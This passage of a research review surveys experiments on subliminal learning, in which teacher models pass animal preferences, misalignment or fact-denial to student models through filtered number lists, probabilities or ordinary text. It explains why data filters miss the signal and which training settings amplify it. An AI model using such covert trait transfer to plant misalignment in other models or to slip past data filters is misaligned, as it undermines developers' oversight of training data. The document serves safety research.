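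Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal instead to what they call divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different biases would predict different tokens. Suppose an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher would both continue a list with 574, but the first would follow it with 384 and the second with 391. Only the number after 574 helps distinguish the teachers. When they left such tokens out of the student's training loss, most of the transfer disappeared.

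Simple number frequencies carry much of the trait in some models and much less in others. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then replaced every number in a neutral model's lists with random draws at those frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Similar manipulations had removed most of the transfer in the instruction-tuned models that Cloud and Schrodi's teams used.

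Blank and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity with and without the trait prompt and took the average difference, which gives a single direction, or steering vector. When they added this vector to a model without the prompt and trained students on the numbers it wrote, the students acquired the trait. Removing the vector from a prompted teacher prevented nearly all of the transfer. Training also shifted the student's internal activity in a direction closely aligned with the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

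The vector could explain how numbers with no apparent link to cats pass on a preference for them. Adding it to a model makes the model favour cats and also changes which numbers it chooses, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes references to cats but not these changes in the numbers. A student that shares the base model can reproduce the changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. This explanation also predicts which traits will not pass to a student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen. Steering could not make the model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs at all, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

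Hadley and Gultepe dispute part of this. In their Gemma and Llama models, a student imitated a steering vector when the researchers had steered the teacher with one, but not when they had prompted the teacher. The two teams used different models and built their vectors differently, so the comparison isn't exact. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, which is harder to explain by a difference in measurement. Blank and colleagues themselves say that one vector does not explain the whole effect in Qwen. A single direction is probably a large part of the mechanism in some models, but not in all of them.

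In their other experiment, Hadley and Gultepe tested where the link between animals and numbers comes from. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened the link if it consisted of associations learned from text. This suggests that much of the link comes from accidents of the weights, some of which may go back to the random initialization. The argument that a base model's tendencies come from earlier data is therefore weaker here than it was for emergent misalignment, where pretraining text contains many villains to learn from.

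Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They trained a small Llama model to continue lists with uniformly random numbers, and estimated for each number whether learning to predict it would push the model towards or away from elephants. They then left 27% of the numbers out of the loss, so that the model read them but was not trained to predict them. The share of answers naming an elephant rose from 17% to 80% when they left out the numbers that pushed hardest against elephants, and fell to about zero when they left out those that pushed hardest in favour. The text was identical in both runs. The work is preliminary, and the most effective numbers differed between models, even those whose training differed only in random seed and data order.

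### Separating the teacher from the text

In the usual experiment, the teacher both writes the training text and is the model the student learns to match. Askin and colleagues separated these roles. They made several teachers misaligned by fine-tuning each on one kind of task in one field, such as tutoring in medicine or summarizing texts about sport. A student learned to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token in a set of responses, which a different model could have written. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers that Qwen students gave, averaged over four kinds of test question.

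| Teacher that supplied the probabilities | Responses by the medical-tutoring model | Responses by the sports-summary model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| Sports summaries | 12.8 | 16.4 |

Replacing the teacher changed the result by 35 to 40 points, while replacing the model that wrote the responses changed it by less than four. Students of the same teacher also misbehaved on the same kinds of requests. With either set of responses, the medical-tutoring teacher's student gave misaligned answers to about three quarters of requests for medical advice, compared with about a fifth for the sports-summary teacher's student. The gap between teachers depends on which two the researchers picked, because a mildly misaligned teacher has less misalignment to pass on.

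The choice of prompts mattered more than who wrote the responses. Before training, a Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. After training to match misaligned teachers' probabilities, students gave such answers 71.5% of the time when the prompts were everyday requests, but only about 30% when they were maths problems, even though there were more than six times as many maths examples. When Askin and colleagues replaced the teachers' maths answers with correct reference solutions, which no misaligned model had written, the students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. Mathematics itself is unlikely to be the cause, because an aligned teacher made misaligned students behave well again on every data source the team tried.

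The trait transferred even when the student wrote its own training text and the teacher only scored each token. In Qwen, removing the student's misaligned texts before each update, 15% to 20% of the total, did not change the final rate of misalignment. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where the misalignment appears and the data control how much of it transfers.

These results go against the data-centric view if "data" means only the text the student trains on. The same responses produced a student that was misaligned half the time with one teacher and about an eighth of the time with another, and correct maths solutions passed on misalignment that nobody could have found in them. A defender can answer that the teacher's probabilities are also data, so the data did carry the trait, and replacing a misaligned teacher's probabilities with an aligned teacher's reversed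 the outcome. The owl experiment fits this broader reading too, although there the student received only the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work by Hu and colleagues that recovered a teacher's trait from such training data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data, so the information is present even if no reader can see it.

The broad reading still doesn't account for how the result depends on the model being trained. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 trained on the same numbers, but only GPT-4.1 nano acquired the trait.

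## Does the trait pass only between models with a shared base?

GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 differ in almost every way, so one failed transfer between them can't show which shared property matters. Tang and colleagues varied the properties separately in small models. Pythia models with 160 million weights all learned from the same collection of text, but some versions share their initial random weights and others share the order in which they saw the text. The versions released as having different initial weights actually had the same ones, so the researchers retrained two models. They also used OLMo models, which have about a billion weights and include versions pretrained on different collections of text.

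These models have not been trained for conversation, so Tang and colleagues measured a preference by the probability of the animal's name after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". They fine-tuned teachers on sentences of this kind and trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's number lists. They trained control students on lists from a model without the preference. The team trained thousands of students with different training settings. Because an average would hide an effect that appears only under some settings, they counted exceedances, which are students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

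| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
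| OLMo: different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition. When teacher and student differed in both initialization and data order, 5,010 Pythia students beat every control. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "biased teacher" and "control", 95% of the shuffles produced 586 or fewer such students. A shared base is not necessary, but the effect is usually tiny without one. Only about one run in ten in that condition both beat every control and gained more than 0.8 points, although the largest gain was 61 points.

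One of the Pythia comparisons nearly isolates the effect of initialization. Changing only the initial random weights cut the median gain from 35.3 points to 1.9, which is hard to reconcile with the view that data alone determines what a model learns. The smaller figures are a poor basis for ranking the other properties, because the test was designed to detect transfer rather than compare its size.

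The models are small, and the traits are mostly preferences for animals, with a few for trees and colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. OLMo students got hardly any worse at this.

Even a shared starting point did not ensure strong transfer. Teachers starting from checkpoints partway through Pythia's pretraining could learn a preference almost perfectly, yet students starting from the same checkpoints acquired little of it. Transfer rose sharply at later checkpoints. When trained on numbers from the 85,000-step checkpoint, students starting from later checkpoints acquired a stronger preference than a student starting from that same checkpoint. The ability to pass on a trait and the ability to acquire one thus develop at different times during pretraining. The theorem about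 shared starting weights gives the direction of a student's first step but doesn't predict these differences.

The signal also takes different forms in different models. Number frequencies carry much of it in Pythia but much less in OLMo. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* found that a simple classifier could barely separate a biased Qwen teacher's lists from a neutral one's, scoring 0.53 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

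In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer between larger models too. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. A result from Blank and colleagues may explain the gap. Adding a model's steering vector for a trait reliably helped that model predict text it had written under the trait prompt, but helped less reliably with text another model had written.

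Sharing a base mattered much less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student continued ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, transfer was stronger than from a teacher built from the student's own base. But the teacher can assign probability to the animal's name even where the text never mentions it. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer within one model and almost eliminated it from the 160-million-weight Pythia to a larger one. Transfer between those two models seems to have depended mostly on the names.

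### The same numbers under different training

Some models show little transfer even when teacher and student are the same model. The open-weight reproduction trained students from three model families with the same LoRA settings. When a Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to love Donald Trump, about 78% of its answers named Trump, compared with 0.06% for a control student. The effects were smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Some Qwen students even named elephants, dogs or tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals.

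*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes much of this inconsistency to the training method. With 10,000 number lists, Qwen picked up a preference for cats most strongly at LoRA rank 8 and a preference for eagles most strongly at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks, and full fine-tuning produced none.

The same study found that the effect depended heavily on context. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. If a value is a tendency that stays stable across situations, a preference that nearly disappears after a routine change of prompt hardly qualifies.

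Feng and colleagues corrected the claim about rank. The earlier comparison had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as rank increased to 256. On the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a rank-1 LoRA student did so 87% of the time.

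Tuning also changed which traits could pass. Preferences for rabbits and frogs did not pass in Blank and colleagues' experiments. Feng and colleagues found that these preferences passed strongly to rank-1 students, but only within a narrow range of learning rates. They ran each setting only once.

A low rank is a form of regularization, meaning it limits how freely training can fit the examples. To test whether LoRA itself was responsible, the researchers tried other forms of regularization. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists never named the cat. With a penalty that kept the update to the weights small, a student of the same rank named it about 80% of the time. The penalty used in the emergent misalignment work kept the bad behaviour narrow, which looks like the opposite result, but it directly discouraged changes in behaviour on other topics, whereas this one only limited the size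 of the update.

More data had a similar effect. With 500,000 different lists, models acquired the preference strongly at every LoRA rank tested and with full fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times was much less effective at high ranks, so the variety of examples mattered more than the number of training steps.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the lists either by memorizing them one by one or by making one simple change that makes all of them somewhat more likely and also makes the student favour cats. Regularization makes memorizing harder, and so does each new list. The hypothesis implies that too low a rank should block a more complex trait, and there is some evidence for this. In the toy experiment with handwritten digits, transfer was strongest at ranks 8 to 64, because recognising ten digits takes more than one or two directions of change.

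The optimizer also affected transfer. Blank and colleagues had argued that transfer requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, but Tang and colleagues achieved it with plain gradient descent, even under full fine-tuning, by using a much higher learning rate. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, plain gradient descent transferred the trait with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps. AdamW, a variant of Adam, worked even with the repeated lists.

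The contrast between ranks looks more general than it is because Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that gave the most transfer. A developer would normally pick the one that gives the best predictions on unseen examples. With that choice, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed at any rank. The 87% therefore shows how much transfer a training method can produce from the data, rather than how much ordinary fine-tuning usually produces.

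Even so, the 3% and the 87% came from identical lists, which contained nothing visible about cats. The broad sense of "data" doesn't explain the difference either, since both students were trained to predict the same tokens. The simple claim that data determines the result is therefore false for a dataset of this size. The results with 500,000 lists suggest a better version, close to Betker's claim, that the training methods produce similar results when there is enough varied data. The choice of base model still mattered at a million lists, as the Llama student showed.

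Feng and colleagues' version of an experiment from *Beyond Owls* (2026) makes it harder to argue that the fully fine-tuned student had simply learned less from the lists. The teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, and students learned to match its probabilities on number lists. LoRA students acquired the habit, most strongly at ranks 3 to 8. The fully fine-tuned student matched the teacher's probabilities just as well but never acquired it. There was only one such teacher and one full fine-tuning run for each setting, but the result clearly shows that two students can fit the same signal equally well and behave differently elsewhere.

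### Recovering the prompt from the numbers

A student may fail to acquire a trait because the numbers contain no information about it, or because the student didn't learn that information. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) separated these possibilities by searching for the teacher's system prompt instead of training a student.

Suppose a model wrote the lists under a prompt s*. If the same model now predicts those lists under some other prompt s, its expected loss is

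L(s) = H + KL(s*, s)

where H is the unavoidable randomness of the teacher's choices and KL is the divergence between the model's probabilities under the two prompts. The divergence is zero when s is the original prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. With unlimited data and a perfect search, the prompt with the lowest loss would therefore be the teacher's own.

The search is approximate because no one can check every possible prompt. Hu and colleagues first trained a block of 128 vectors in place of the system prompt. They then asked the model to repeat its system prompt, which turned the vectors into sentences, and kept the sentences that best predicted the numbers. One recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats," and 18 of 20 named the right animal. On average, Qwen's loss on its teachers' lists was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.437 with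 the recovered prompts, and 0.410 with the true prompt.

The method also recovered the animal from lists written by two Llama models whose students had changed very little after ordinary LoRA training, so the data contained information that the students had not picked up. Hu and colleagues suspected that this kind of training was poorly suited to learning something that works like a system prompt. They tried adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt in training and testing, and they tried training only the table that converts tokens into vectors. Both changes produced subliminal learning in the Llama students.

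This makes failed transfers hard to interpret. For example, Ministral showed almost no transfer in the reproduction, but this might be due to the fixed training settings rather than the model itself. Nobody appears to have tried these changes on it. The lists do carry the trait, which supports the broad reading of "data", but the search recovered it using the same model that had written the lists. GPT-5.4-mini was given examples from the lists and proposed prompts over many rounds, but it never named the animal. The search was also much less reliable when the researchers had created the teacher's preference with a steering vector, and there may be no short prompt that describes such a vector well.

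### When the teacher writes ordinary text

Traits pass between model families more readily when the training data is ordinary text than when it is numbers, even after filters have removed apparent references to the trait. Researchers disagree about whether the text carries a hidden signal like the one in the numbers or the filters leave faint associations that any model, and perhaps a careful reader, could pick up.

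Feng and colleagues found evidence of such associations in a published dataset written by a teacher that favored Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A second language model, given the same filtering instructions as the first, rejected about half of a sample of these answers and only 2% of the others. Rank-1 students trained on a new version of the dataset, filtered by the second model, named Catholicism about half as often. Readable traces therefore seem to account for a good part of the effect. The rest could come from subtler traces or from something else, and the comparison is based on one run.

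In *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), Arthur Conmy is less sure of the cause. Conmy studied traits that the teacher models already had, including a Qwen model's tendency to deny documented facts that are politically sensitive in China. A Llama model trained on 20,000 of the Qwen model's answers to general prompts picked up this tendency. A filter flagged only four of those answers as touching on sensitive Chinese topics, and a Llama model trained without them still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before training. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content may be responsible. If so, the training data would again contain a readable trace of the trait, though a less obvious one.

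Deleting data had failed to lower the rate of denial, but it fell to about 5% when Conmy added 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest model. Adding the same questions with the Qwen teacher's answers raised it to 48%.
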